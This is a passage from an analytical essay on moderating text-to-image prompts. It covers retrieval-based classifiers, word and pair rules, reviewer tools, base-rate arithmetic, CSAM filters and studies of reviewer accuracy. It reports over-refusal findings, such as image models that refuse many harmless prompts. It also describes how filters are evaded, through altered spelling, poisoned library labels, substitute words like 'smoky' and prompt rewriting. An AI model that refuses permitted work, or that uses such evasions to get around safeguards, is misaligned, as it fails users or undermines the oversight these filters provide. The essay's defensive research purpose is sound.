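Chen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Each cutoff for flagging a prompt gives one precision value and one recall value, and the curve plots these pairs. The area is 1 if every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. If the scores are random, the area is roughly the share of harmful prompts in the test.

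The researchers took test prompts from three sources. The first was a part of CoPro that they had kept out of training. The second, I2P++, combines ordinary photo captions, which they assumed were safe, with prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts associated with inappropriate pictures. The third, Unsafe Diffusion, is much smaller.

| Classifier | CoPro | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
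| Older, smaller classifier | 0.981 | 0.361 | 0.949 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned without retrieval | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.867 |
| Class-RAG with its original library | 1.000 | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Class-RAG given no examples | not reported | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| Class-RAG with an extended library | not reported | 0.791 | 0.985 |

The perfect scores on CoPro are weak evidence that retrieval helps, since Llama 3 did just as well without it. They are also weak evidence of how well the method would work on real users' prompts, because a language model wrote CoPro's. A model that learns to recognise one author's style of harmful prompt may do badly on everyone else's, and the results on I2P++ suggest this happened here. I2P's 4,700 or so prompts make up roughly 16% of I2P++, so random scores would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.16, and Llama 3 without retrieval did no better.

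Class-RAG scored only 0.229 with its original library. When Chen and colleagues gave the same system no examples, it scored 0.377, so the unsuitable examples seem to have lowered its score. The same happened on Unsafe Diffusion, though the difference was smaller. A service that starts retrieving from a poor library may therefore make its filter worse.

The score rose to 0.791 when Chen and colleagues added 1,691 labelled examples without retraining the model. They took the examples from parts of I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion that they had set aside, so the examples closely resembled the test prompts. The result shows what a service could gain once it has collected and labelled examples of a new kind of request, but not that the system can recognise such requests without those examples.

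Nearly all the harmful prompts in I2P++ come from people using image generators, while the harmless ones are plain descriptions of photographs. The added examples may therefore have taught the system to tell typical image prompts from captions, as well as harmful prompts from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues did not test this. A fairer test would use harmless prompts from the same users, with the same phrases, such as "highly detailed" and "digital art".

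Even the 0.791 would be lower on a live service where harmful requests were much rarer than in this test. Llama 3 is also an old model, and a current one might do much better on I2P++ with no examples.

### Altered spelling

Chen and colleagues also altered the test prompts in eight ways, such as adding typing errors, splitting words or replacing letters with similar-looking characters. Class-RAG averaged 0.938 across the original and altered CoPro prompts, compared with 0.908 for Llama 3 without retrieval. On a second set of CoPro prompts, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.920 and 0.915. Adding punctuation inside words in the I2P++ prompts cut the extended system's score from 0.791 to 0.318.

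Altered spelling can make the search retrieve irrelevant examples before the language model sees anything. In one case from the paper, the new prompt describes a clock tower behind a building, with stray spaces breaking up the words. The search retrieved four examples, none of which mentions a tower or a building. Two are about old men, one is about a dancer at a festival and one is about a child twirling. A service could reduce this problem by correcting the spelling before it searches.

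### Updating the library instead of retraining

The main advantage of a library is that a service can change it quickly. Chen and colleagues estimate that an update takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model usually takes days to weeks. If a new kind of abuse appears one evening, reviewers could add examples that night. A company could also use the same model for products with different rules by keeping a separate library for each.

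A fairly small number of examples can make a large difference. The table shows how the score on I2P++ rose as Chen and colleagues added examples. They chose each smaller set by clustering, so that it represented the full set.

| Examples added | Score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 |
| 212 | 0.548 |
| 425 | 0.634 |
| 850 | 0.685 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 |

The first 212 examples in the library brought more than half of the total gain. Retrieving more examples for each prompt also helped, but the benefit levelled off at about eight, and each extra example gives the language model more text to process. Enlarging the library adds little computation by comparison, since the model still processes only the few examples nearest to the prompt.

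The system is much easier to make stricter than to make more lenient. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library, removed the explanations and ran the CoPro test again. More than 99% of the harmless prompts that the model had rated safe were now rated unsafe, but only about 12% of the harmful prompts changed to safe. The researchers attributed this to Llama 3's earlier safety training, which had taught it to recognise harmful content however the examples were labelled.

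This offers some protection if someone slips a harmful prompt into the library with a "safe" label. But it also means that mistaken "unsafe" labels can quickly cause false alarms, and adding safe examples may not be enough to undo a false alarm that comes from the model itself. If a service adds a batch of user-reported prompts and some of the reports are wrong, anyone who then types something similar could be refused. Before an update goes live, reviewers should run it on a sample of ordinary requests and count how many new refusals it causes.

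### Retrieval since 2024

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with its 11 nearest neighbours in a bank of harmful prompts and its 11 nearest in a bank of harmless ones. A small classifier then makes the decision from these two sets of similarities, without a large language model. The search takes milliseconds.

Zhang and colleagues use several neighbours because a single one can mislead. The nearest neighbour of "a man licking a woman's hair" was an explicit prompt, apparently because of the word "licking". When the system used more neighbours, it correctly left the prompt alone. But with 20 or more, the search began to return prompts that had little to do with the new one.

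Zhang and colleagues also found that CLIP's embeddings needed adjusting, because CLIP did not learn to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a small network to move the two kinds further apart. Without it, the share of nudity that the full system removed fell from 92.8% to 83.2%. When the full system flags a prompt, it also generates the picture, finds the explicit part and blurs it before the user sees anything.

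When the researchers used retrieval alone and blocked every flagged prompt, they removed 74.5% of the nudity. This is hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which the same stage flagged 98% or 99% of similar prompts, because blocking that many should have removed nearly all the nudity. The results for the full system also vary, from 92.8% in one test to 99.5% in another on what appears to be the same set of prompts. The researchers judged the effect on harmless prompts by picture quality and did not count false alarms. They tested only sexual content, on a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. Using several neighbours from both sides is sensible, but these figures are weak evidence of how well it would work in a live service.

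Retrieval can also help judge finished pictures. In *PRJ* (2025), Fu, Jing and colleagues use one model to describe a picture in words, look up those words in a collection of descriptions of harmful content, and ask a language model to decide how harmful the picture is. This collection is closer to a written policy than to a record of past requests, so it can cover kinds of harm that nobody has requested yet, as long as someone has described them.

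Other recent filters don't use a library. *SafeGuider* (2025) and *InGuard* (2026) both train a classifier on the embeddings that the image model uses. This avoids the need to store examples, but training encodes them in the classifier's weights, so developers normally have to retrain it to cover something new. *LiSA* (2026), which deals with AI agents rather than image prompts, points out that failures are rare, users report them only occasionally, and repeated retraining is often impractical. LiSA therefore organises the reports into reusable guidance for a filter that otherwise stays the same.

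### The privacy cost

A service has to keep past prompts to search them, and prompts can reveal a good deal about the people who typed them. When Wang and colleagues published DiffusionDB, they replaced usernames with coded versions because some prompts might contain sensitive information and linking them to the people who wrote them could cause harm. Each person's prompts still share the same code, so a revealing detail in one prompt could help to identify who wrote all the others.

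Wang and colleagues did not notify the users, conduct an ethics review, or analyze how the dataset might affect them. They point out that the server was public, its rules banned personal information in prompts, and users had agreed to terms placing their images in the public domain. People can also ask for their images to be removed. Someone who types a prompt into a private chat has agreed to much less, and may also upload a photograph of a friend or a child.

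A moderation library needs far less data than a full log. Class-RAG's original library had about 7,000 entries, none of which needs a username, and a service could delete an entry on request without retraining anything. Chen and colleagues state that they used no data that names or uniquely identifies private individuals. That protects privacy, but requests to undress a classmate or colleague may include such information. A service could replace the name with a general term such as "a named woman" before storing the prompt, which would keep the part needed to find similar requests.

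Storing pictures is riskier because, in a library of confirmed abuse, some would be sexual images of real people who never agreed to them. A search like PromptMagician's needs only an embedding of each picture, but a reviewer checking the results needs the picture itself. The service could use only the embeddings and prompts for routine searches and restrict access to the pictures, but reviewers would then have less evidence for judging whether two requests are alike.

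## What a human reviewer sees

Even with word scores and search results, a reviewer still has hundreds of prompts and pictures to compare. PromptMagician displays the words and pictures on one screen, which Feng and colleagues thought might help moderators.

### The map and the detail view

The main window is a map of pictures, some retrieved from DiffusionDB and others generated from the user's prompt. A method called t-SNE turns the 1,024 numbers that describe each picture and its prompt into a position on the map, keeping similar items close together. Zoomed out, the map shows a representative picture for each cluster and faint rectangles for the rest of the pictures. Zooming in gradually reveals these pictures and their keywords. The distances between clusters are only a rough guide to similarity, so neighbouring clusters aren't necessarily alike.

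Each keyword sits at the average position of the pictures whose prompts contain it, with each picture counted once for every time its prompt uses the keyword. If a picture at 2 on the horizontal axis uses a keyword once and another at 8 uses it twice, the keyword goes at (2 + 8 + 8) ÷ 3, or 6. A keyword that appears in two distant clusters can therefore land between them, beside pictures whose prompts don't contain it. A reviewer can check by clicking the keyword, which highlights the pictures whose prompts do contain it.

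Users can also sort the pictures by typing two opposite words, such as "cute" and "ugly". CLIP measures how similar each picture is to the two words, and the program turns the similarities, *s₁* and *s₂*, into a rating between 0 and 1:

rating = exp(s₁) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)]

A moderator might type "violent" and "peaceful". If a picture has a similarity of 0.29 to the first word and 0.24 to the second, its rating is only 0.51, which may still be among the highest in the collection. The ratings can be used to rank pictures, but they don't give the probability that a picture is violent.

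Dragging across part of the map opens the selected pictures in a detail view. Most of the paper calls this the "Local Exploration View", but the paragraph on moderation calls it the "Local Explanation View". The view lists the pictures with their full prompts and settings, beside a table with a dot wherever a picture's prompt contains a keyword. Selecting a keyword highlights it in the prompts, so the user can find it without reading each one in full.

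### Reviewing one group of pictures

Suppose an image service for schools bans pictures of people smoking. On the map, a reviewer notices a cluster of 60 pictures of people in dark, rainy streets, and 18 of them show someone with a cigarette. None of the prompts mentions cigarettes or smoking. The keywords near the cluster include "detective" and "film noir", so the reviewer opens the detail view and compares pictures made with and without each keyword.

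| Keywords in the prompt | Pictures | Pictures with a cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| "detective" and "film noir" | 20 | 14 |
| "detective" only | 16 | 2 |
| "film noir" only | 12 | 2 |
| neither | 12 | 0 |

A cigarette appears in 16 of the 36 pictures with "detective" in the prompt (44%), 16 of the 32 with "film noir" (50%), and 70% of those with both. A rule against the pair therefore looks better than a rule against either word alone.

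The reviewer then reads the 20 prompts that contain both keywords and notices that 13 of them also contain "smoky", as in "smoky light". Of those 13, 12 led to a picture with a cigarette, compared with 2 of the 7 prompts without "smoky". The two keywords may have looked important together only because people who write "detective" and "film noir" also tend to write "smoky".

### Testing whether a word causes the effect

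The table in the detail view shows that certain words and certain kinds of picture occur together. To find out whether a word causes the cigarette to appear, the reviewer has to generate the picture again without that word and keep everything else the same, including the starting noise and the guidance scale. PromptMagician normally picks the guidance scale at random from a range.

Suppose the reviewer takes the 13 prompts that contain all three terms, deletes one term at a time, and generates new pictures. Of the 13 new pictures, 11 still show a cigarette when "film noir" is deleted, but only 2 do when "smoky" is deleted, so "smoky" seems to be what leads the model to add cigarettes to these scenes. The reviewer should repeat the test with several starting noises, and also try deleting an unimportant word such as "rainy", because any change to a prompt can alter the picture somewhat.

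A rule against either the word or the pair isn't justified in this case. A ban on "smoky" would stop pupils from making pictures of smoky mountains. A ban on the pair would block harmless detective pictures, and a pupil who left out "film noir" would usually still get a picture with a cigarette. No one here asked for a cigarette, so it would make more sense to check the finished pictures. If the prompts had said "cigarette", a rule against that one word might have been reasonable for a school service.

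In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user wants a picture of her cat in the style of Japanese animation. She sees that the prompts of pictures she likes share the keywords "Hayao Miyazaki", "Studio Ghibli" and "Totoro". She leaves out "Totoro", a film character, because it affects the subject too much, and adds the other two to her prompt. The new pictures have the style she wanted, but she also narrowed the range of the guidance scale, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the keywords.

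In *PrompTHis*, Guo, Shao and colleagues describe a tool for comparing versions of a prompt. It places pictures on a map and links those with similar prompts, labelling each link with the words added or removed. One artist they interviewed had used the words "head" and "shoulder" in a prompt and got a picture containing shampoo, presumably because of the brand Head & Shoulders. A reviewer reading only the prompt would be unlikely to predict that.

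Guo and colleagues asked 11 postgraduate students to study three recorded sessions of image-making with the tool. The students scored 95.76% when naming the words that distinguished two groups of pictures, but only 78.18% when describing a word's influence. Some noticed a word's most obvious effect but missed that it had a different effect in other prompts. A moderator could make the same mistake by studying a word in one group of pictures and then banning it everywhere.

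Reviewers can't run this test for some kinds of harm, since generating a sexual image of a real person to find out which word causes it would create another abusive image. In those cases they have to rely on the word's association with such requests. That can be enough for a rule if the word reliably identifies people who want such pictures, but if the word has no effect on the picture, those people can leave it out and get the same result.

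### What PromptMagician's user study measured

Feng and colleagues tested PromptMagician with 12 people aged 24 to 32 from one university, mostly undergraduate and master's students. All had some experience with image generators, but none took part as a moderator. After an introduction, they practiced by trying to recreate given pictures. They then spent up to 20 minutes with each of three systems, making pictures on a theme such as "city".

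Participants rated PromptMagician higher than both comparison systems on every measure of support for creativity. One of those systems retrieved similar pictures but recommended no keywords. The other showed only newly generated pictures and used a program called Promptist to rewrite prompts automatically.

Participants also rated statements about PromptMagician from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On average, they gave 4.58 to the statement that the recommended keywords helped in creating the target images, and 4.50 to the statement that the detail view helped to validate keywords. There are no equivalent ratings for the other systems. The ratings are also opinions, and the researchers did not check whether participants were right about what a keyword did.

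Some of the comments are relevant to moderation. One participant said that comparing pictures with different keywords helped rule out words that were common but had nothing to do with the desired effect. In the system without keywords, participants had to read the original prompts one by one, which became tedious when the prompts were long, and reviewers would face the same problem.

Feng and colleagues also interviewed five experts from the Midjourney community, including professional creators and advertising designers. Neither the study nor the interviews can show whether reviewers would find harmful prompts faster, miss fewer of them or write better rules. A moderator might never see the harmless requests that a bad rule blocks, because they are not among the pictures on the screen.

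### Seeing what a rule would catch

Tools for moderating written comments deal with this problem by running a new rule on past comments before it takes effect. *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation* describes interviews with 19 people who publish videos or other material online and use word filters on the comments they receive. They struggled to write good filters because they couldn't easily tell what a filter caught. The researchers built FilterBuddy, a tool for YouTube creators that shows the comments each filter captures. Creators can preview these comments before they switch the filter on, according to Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate*. In an early evaluation, creators said the tool also helped them understand their audiences, but we can't tell from that whether their filters made fewer mistakes.

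In *ModSandbox*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in a controlled experiment. They first interviewed five volunteer moderators on Reddit, where moderators write word rules for the program AutoModerator. Two of the five tested new rules by posting from spare accounts. Their tool instead runs a rule on existing posts and highlights the words that triggered it. It also uses embeddings to list posts that the rule may have missed or caught by mistake.

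The experiment involved 20 volunteer moderators and 595 posts from a forum about careers in computing. To spare participants from reading abuse, the researchers set two harmless tasks: catching posts that asked how to get a computing job without a relevant degree, and catching posts related to Covid-19. Everyone first wrote rules with a basic tool. Ten people then revised their rules with ModSandbox, while the other ten used the basic tool again.

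The preview clearly changed how many posts the rules caught. In the task about degrees, one moderator's first rule caught 552 of the 595 posts, but after using ModSandbox, their rules caught 108. All six people whose rules had caught more than 50 posts narrowed them, and the other four broadened theirs.

Song and colleagues also measured how far the moderators' rules agreed on which posts to catch (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

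| Task and group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees, ModSandbox | 0.037 | 0.156 |
| Degrees, basic tool twice | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Covid-19, ModSandbox | 0.614 | 0.732 |
| Covid-19, basic tool twice | 0.773 | 0.676 |

Agreement rose with ModSandbox and fell without it, but it was still very low in the task about degrees. In the Covid-19 task, the ModSandbox group ended with slightly lower agreement than the other group had started with. People can also agree on a bad rule, so agreement doesn't show that a rule is accurate. The researchers did not score the rules for accuracy because the two people they hired to label the posts often disagreed about which ones a rule should catch.

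The list of likely mistakes worked well for posts about degrees, which resembled one another, but was much less helpful for Covid-19, which came up in posts on many different subjects. Two participants suggested that the tool also recommend the most frequent words in the posts they had collected as keywords. PromptMagician does something similar, so a moderation tool could sensibly combine its keyword suggestions with a preview on a large sample of ordinary requests.

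### Word rules compared with written instructions

A preview doesn't help if no list of words can express what the moderator means. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build filters for political comments on YouTube. Each person labelled 100 comments for testing, then spent up to 15 minutes on each of three methods: writing word rules, labelling examples to train a model, and describing unwanted comments to a language model.

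Precision was about the same for word rules and written descriptions, but recall was 0.232 higher for the descriptions, which means they caught about 23 more of every 100 unwanted comments. Participants understood the mistakes of word rules best, but they couldn't always fix them. One person tried to catch personal attacks on organisations by combining a list of attacking phrases with a list of organisations, but the two lists couldn't express who was attacking whom. Rules that look for pairs of words in an image prompt have the same limitation.

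Participants still found word rules easiest for blocking a specific topic or event. Even with written descriptions, precision stopped improving within minutes, partly because they kept adding new kinds of unwanted comments instead of making their existing descriptions more exact.

*Promptimizer* (2025) describes YouTube creators using a tool called Puffin to make 41 comment filters, about four each, with the help of a language model. The creators found that Puffin could handle more specialised preferences than YouTube's list of blocked words. Those who did not plan to keep using it typically said they had too few comments to need it.

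### How explanations affect speed and accuracy

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested a way to combine word rules with a model. People chose words, and the system reported a comment only if it contained one of those words and the model classified it as toxic. The researchers had earlier tried a version of the model alone in a Reddit community, but the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

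The experiment used 240 paid online workers, not moderators. Some wrote rules for Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the model was trained on, and others for Reddit comments, on which the model did much worse. For each site, one group wrote ordinary word rules without the model. The other groups saw the model's verdicts alone, with the words behind each verdict highlighted, or with both the highlighting and a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often.

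Combining the model with people's rules gave higher precision than the model alone on both sites. It also beat ordinary word rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. The explanations didn't lead to better rules on either site. People with the 15-word list wrote rules faster than those who saw only verdicts, but their combined rules were significantly less precise on Reddit.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose common words that predicted toxicity poorly, such as a swear word that Reddit users often use harmlessly. But 58.6% of people chose that word in both the group with the list and the group that saw only verdicts, so it can't explain the difference by itself. A list of suggested keywords can save time without improving the rules, which is a reason to test each of PromptMagician's suggestions before using it to block requests.

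The best evidence on professional moderators comes from Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 English posts each, 800 in each of three forms. The first form showed only the post. The second added the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke. The third highlighted parts of the post and labelled the role of each, for example as the target of an attack or a dehumanising comparison.

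The general rule made no difference to speed. The labelled highlights saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which would amount to about 35 minutes in an eight-hour shift spent entirely on such posts. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation. With the labelled highlights, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster, while 12% became slower. All the moderators who slowed down had started with the labelled highlights, so they may still have been getting used to the posts.

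People prepared these explanations because the best available model was right only about half the time. To imitate a fairly good model, the researchers made 10% of the explanations wrong and used harmless posts for another 10%. The time saved therefore depends on good explanations. PromptMagician's highlights contain less information than the ones Calabrese and colleagues tested, because they show where a keyword is but not its role in the request.

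Wrong advice can also mislead people. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested AI help for people reporting illegal content under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law on online platforms. It compared conventional explanations of the AI's advice with "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI was right, people chose the correct legal provision 86.7% of the time with conventional explanations and 82.0% with evaluative AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They were somewhat faster with conventional explanations. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell substantially, but less so with evaluative AI.

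None of these experiments asked people to judge image prompts, and most dealt with written comments or posts. A comment is complete when a moderator reads it, but a prompt can produce many different pictures. The experiments therefore can't show whether seeing prompts and pictures together helps reviewers.

A direct test could follow the design of *ComplLLM* (2026), in which people get no help, two kinds of explanatory hint, or only an AI's verdict when judging whether online conversations are toxic. Reviewers of image requests could see prompts alone, prompts with highlighted keywords, or the full display of keywords and pictures. Researchers could then measure how many harmful requests the reviewers found, how long they took, and how many harmless requests their rules blocked.

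### The display can also help people get around the rules

A display that shows moderators which words produce a certain kind of picture can also show them to someone who wants that picture. Participants in the studies by Feng and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues discovered words with surprisingly strong effects. In the school example, a pupil who can't type "cigarette" could learn from the display that "smoky" often produces one. PromptMagician's code and DiffusionDB are both public, so anyone can explore words this way.

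A moderation team's version of the display would reveal more, because it would show which requests got past the service's own filters. The service can restrict access to the display and not tell users which word caused a refusal. But Song and colleagues point out that one advantage of word rules is that moderators can explain a mistaken removal. A user whose harmless request was refused also needs to know which word to change.

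## From word scores to blocking rules

To act on a high word score, a service needs a rule that pairs a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, with an action, such as refusing the request. Mistakes do more harm with some actions than with others. Showing a warning to everyone who types "blood" would be a small nuisance, but closing their accounts would shut out people who were making Halloween cards.

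### Forms a rule can take

The simplest rule refuses every request that contains a listed word. A moderator can write one in seconds and explain any refusal by pointing to the word. Midjourney appears to use such a list, according to Liu, Khakzar and colleagues in *Latent Guard*. But the rule also refuses every harmless use of the word. If the program matches the letters "gun" even inside longer words, it will also refuse a request for a burgundy sofa.

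A pair rule blocks a request only if it contains both words of a pair. A service can write many such rules by combining two lists. For example, 1,000 names and 50 words for undress make 50,000 pairs. In the invented log described earlier, requiring a second word removed most of the false alarms and still caught most of the harmful prompts. However, the rule misses a request if either word isn't in the text, such as when the user uploads a photograph instead of typing a name. It also ignores how the words relate, so it would block a request for a picture of an actress standing beside a nude statue.

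A weighted score can take more words into account. Suppose a celebrity's name adds 2 points, a word for nudity adds 3, "statue" subtracts 2, and the service refuses any request that scores 5 or more. The service would refuse a request for a nude picture of the celebrity, which scores 5, but allow one for the celebrity beside a nude statue, which scores 3. But a long prompt can also reach 5 through several unrelated, mildly suspicious words, and prompts of 20 or more terms are common. A weighted score also makes it harder to tell a user which word caused the refusal.

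A score is useful because the service can move the threshold. Some companies let their customers adjust the threshold for the whole moderation system. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* describes a setting for developers who use the company's FLUX image models. It runs from 0, the strictest, to 5, with 2 as the default.

A service can also use any of these conditions to send a request to a reviewer instead of refusing it, and the reviewer can notice the statue or look at the uploaded photograph. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a report on AI companies' measures against child sexual abuse, records OpenAI's statement that every flag from its detection systems for child sexual abuse material leads to human review. But people expect a picture within seconds, so if the service holds it until someone has looked at it, the delay feels much like a refusal. If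 the service releases the picture first, the review may come after the harm.

### Why rare abuse produces so many false alarms

To choose between refusing requests automatically and sending them to reviewers, a service needs to know how often its flags are right. As the earlier example of 10,000 requests showed, this depends on the base rate as well as on the rule:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

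The numerator is the share of all requests that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds to this the share that are harmless and flagged, which gives the share of all requests that are flagged.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. A blocking rule with 80% recall flags 4,000 of them. With a false positive rate of 2%, it also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless requests. Only 4,000 of the 23,900 flagged requests are harmful, so the rule's precision is 17%. The table shows how the same rule performs as harmful requests become more common.

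| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 19,900 | 17% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 19,000 | 68% |
| 50% | 400,000 | 10,000 | 98% |

Dividing the rule's recall by its false positive rate gives 80 ÷ 2, or 40, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 40. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds are 1 to 199 before the flag and 40 to 199 after it. For most of the rule's flags to be correct, more than 1 request in 41, or about 2.4%, must be harmful.

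Automatic refusal therefore suits a surge of abusive requests, such as the one Grok received in the winter of 2025–26. When half of all requests are harmful, the rule stops 40 harmful requests for every harmless one. Reviewers would add little because they would agree with 98% of the flags, and they could not keep up with 410,000 of them.

When only 0.5% of requests are harmful, automatic refusal blocks about five harmless requests for every harmful one. Reviewers can sort the 23,900 flags, but at 15 seconds each this would take about 100 hours. A service without enough reviewers has to find a more precise rule or accept missing more harmful requests. It would have to reduce the false positive rate from 2% to 0.4% to make half of its flags correct at the same recall.

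A service may decide to refuse requests that look like attempts to make sexual images of children even if precision is so low that most of the flags are wrong, because the harm is so serious and a user refused by mistake loses only a picture. Banning or reporting the user on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

A service can also raise the base rate by applying a rule only where abuse is more common. If 20% of requests from accounts with a confirmed violation are harmful, the rule that was right 17% of the time across the whole service would be right 91% of the time for these accounts. The service could then refuse their flagged requests automatically and send everyone else's to reviewers. This wouldn't help against people who open a new account for each attempt.

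### Pair rules in real services

The clearest published accounts of pair rules concern sexual images of children, where a service may allow each half of the pair by itself. AI Horde, a free network in which volunteers' computers generate the pictures, has such a rule. Its founder, dbzer0, in *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, describes how it works. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

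AI Horde first searched prompts for text patterns, which took weeks of work to maintain as users changed their wording. Its newer filter applies the pair rule to the finished picture. CLIP scores how well each word on a list describes the picture. Some of the words indicate a child and others sexual content, and the filter censors a picture only if it finds both.

The prompt still affects the decision, because certain words in it raise a picture's score for one half of the pair by 0.05. Most scores lie between 0.13 and 0.22, so this can push a borderline picture over the threshold but makes little difference to a picture that scores low. AI Horde can therefore use words that would cause too many false alarms if each blocked a request by itself.

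During development, the filter consistently censored nude pictures of pregnant women because the pictures scored high on a word meant to detect children. To fix this, dbzer0 added a check for pregnancy that raises the threshold. In dbzer0's tests, the final version produced "very few false positives", mostly in anime-style pictures. The account gives no error rates, so readers cannot estimate the filter's recall from it.

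Civitai, the model-sharing site whose prompts De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic studied, has a pair rule that rewrites prompts. Civitai's *Calling All LLM Enthusiasts!* (2025) explains that the system removes any references to minors from prompts that ask for sexual or suggestive content, and leaves them in other prompts. Rewriting makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets a picture, though they may not understand why it differs from what they asked for.

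Civitai said its existing safeguards sometimes reduced picture quality and were hard to adapt to newer image models. It offered $1,000 to anyone who could build a replacement using a small language model. The model would judge separately whether a prompt was sexual and whether it referred to a minor, and the rule would combine those judgments instead of two listed words. The criteria for entries included avoiding false positives, but the announcement doesn't give the old system's error rate.

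Between April 2024 and January 2025, the site Civitai detected 252,511 prompts that seemed to seek sexual images of children, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025). This was 0.027% of all requests, which implies a total of about 935 million. Civitai combines keywords with a trained model that also considers the user's earlier prompts, and human reviewers check everything the automatic system flags. Civitai supplied the figures, and Thorn, the child-safety organisation that published the report, did not check them.

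The 0.027% isn't a true base rate, because it leaves out requests that the system missed and may include false alarms. But if the true rate is near 0.027%, the rule in the invented example would have a precision of only about 1%. Civitai's own false positive rate must be far below 2%, because wrongly flagging 2% of harmless requests would mean flagging far more than 0.027% of all requests.

Civitai also showed users 1,262,555 warnings, exactly five times the number of detected prompts. It explains this number by saying that warnings appear before the system has finished judging the user's intent. In the annual report by Portnoff and Simpson, both numbers are higher, at 1,691,460 and 338,292, but the ratio is again exactly five. Civitai may have calculated one number from the other, or five warnings may count as one violation. Either way, the warnings aren't an independent measure of how often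 the system intervened.

The earlier report said that Civitai would provide accuracy figures for a new version of its prompt check in time for the next report, which repeated the promise. Both reports give an accuracy figure of 75% to 80% for Civitai, but it is for the models that check finished pictures for minors and sexual content, and it doesn't separate missed pictures from false alarms.

How a service acts on a detection greatly affects how many reports it sends. Invoke, another image service, detected 2,822 abusive prompts over a similar period and sent the same number of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them. Civitai, with about 90 times as many detections, sent only 178, because it reports pictures that a reviewer has confirmed as abuse. Invoke says that its system errs on the side of false positives, so some of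 its reports could concern innocent people. It also says that it hasn't found an abusive prompt that the system missed, but it had no check on finished pictures that could have revealed one.

### Harmless requests that services refuse

The best measurements of wrongly refused image requests come from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*. They used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts that contain something alarming, such as requests for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft or for James Bond's driving record. They also made harmful counterparts for most of a smaller set of 1,800 prompts, then gave both sets to four image models, testing one of them in two ways.

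| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3, through the developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Systems that were safer on the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones. But the operator's choices also matter a lot, since DALL-E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as it did through the developer interface. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both but applied them more strictly to the general public.

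Ordinary users would have seen different refusal rates from these. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse, so the test consists of difficult cases. They also ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its lowest safety tolerance, the strictest setting in Black Forest Labs' current guide. All the models are now old, and current systems may do much better.

The results still show how well a refusal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar. For DALL-E 3 through the developer interface, a refusal multiplied the odds that a prompt was harmful by about 3 (57.2 ÷ 18.5). For the other systems, the figure was between 1.5 and 1.7. A filter that multiplies the odds by 40 on ordinary traffic may therefore do little to distinguish prompts about war crimes from prompts about war films.

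On prompts about illegal activities, two systems did worse than chance. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. One refused prompt asked for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes. The harmful version, which went through, asked for people in a warehouse planning the routes on a map. Both prompts mention heroin, so a rule against that word couldn't have told them apart. Word filters can't explain all the refusals, because FLUX1.1 Pro relies on checking the finished picture. Cheng and colleagues could see only whether each system refused.

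Whether a refusal is wrong also depends on the service's policy. The test treats educational uses of copyrighted material as harmless, but a company may choose to refuse such requests.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompts to avoid refusals. This cut ChatGPT's refusals of harmless prompts about illegal activities from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, 66.2% of them did. A rewrite that changes the meaning does little to help a user who needs a particular scene.

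Overblocking affects people much more when their subjects share words with abuse. An anatomy teacher needs to name parts of the body, and a news illustrator may need to show a bombing. OpenAI recognises this problem in medicine. Its rules against images of child nudity set separate thresholds for contexts such as medical images, according to Portnoff and Simpson.

People who make pictures of children or clothing have similar problems. Mr_Who_Are_You complained in *False Prompt Blocks*, a post on a Google developer forum, that the service refused any prompt containing words such as "adolescent" and "boy". FASHN AI, a company that makes fashion images, announced in *Improved Safety System to Reduce False Positives* (2025) that it had retrained its moderation system after users reported mistaken blocks. It expected some false alarms involving children, lingerie and swimwear to continue.

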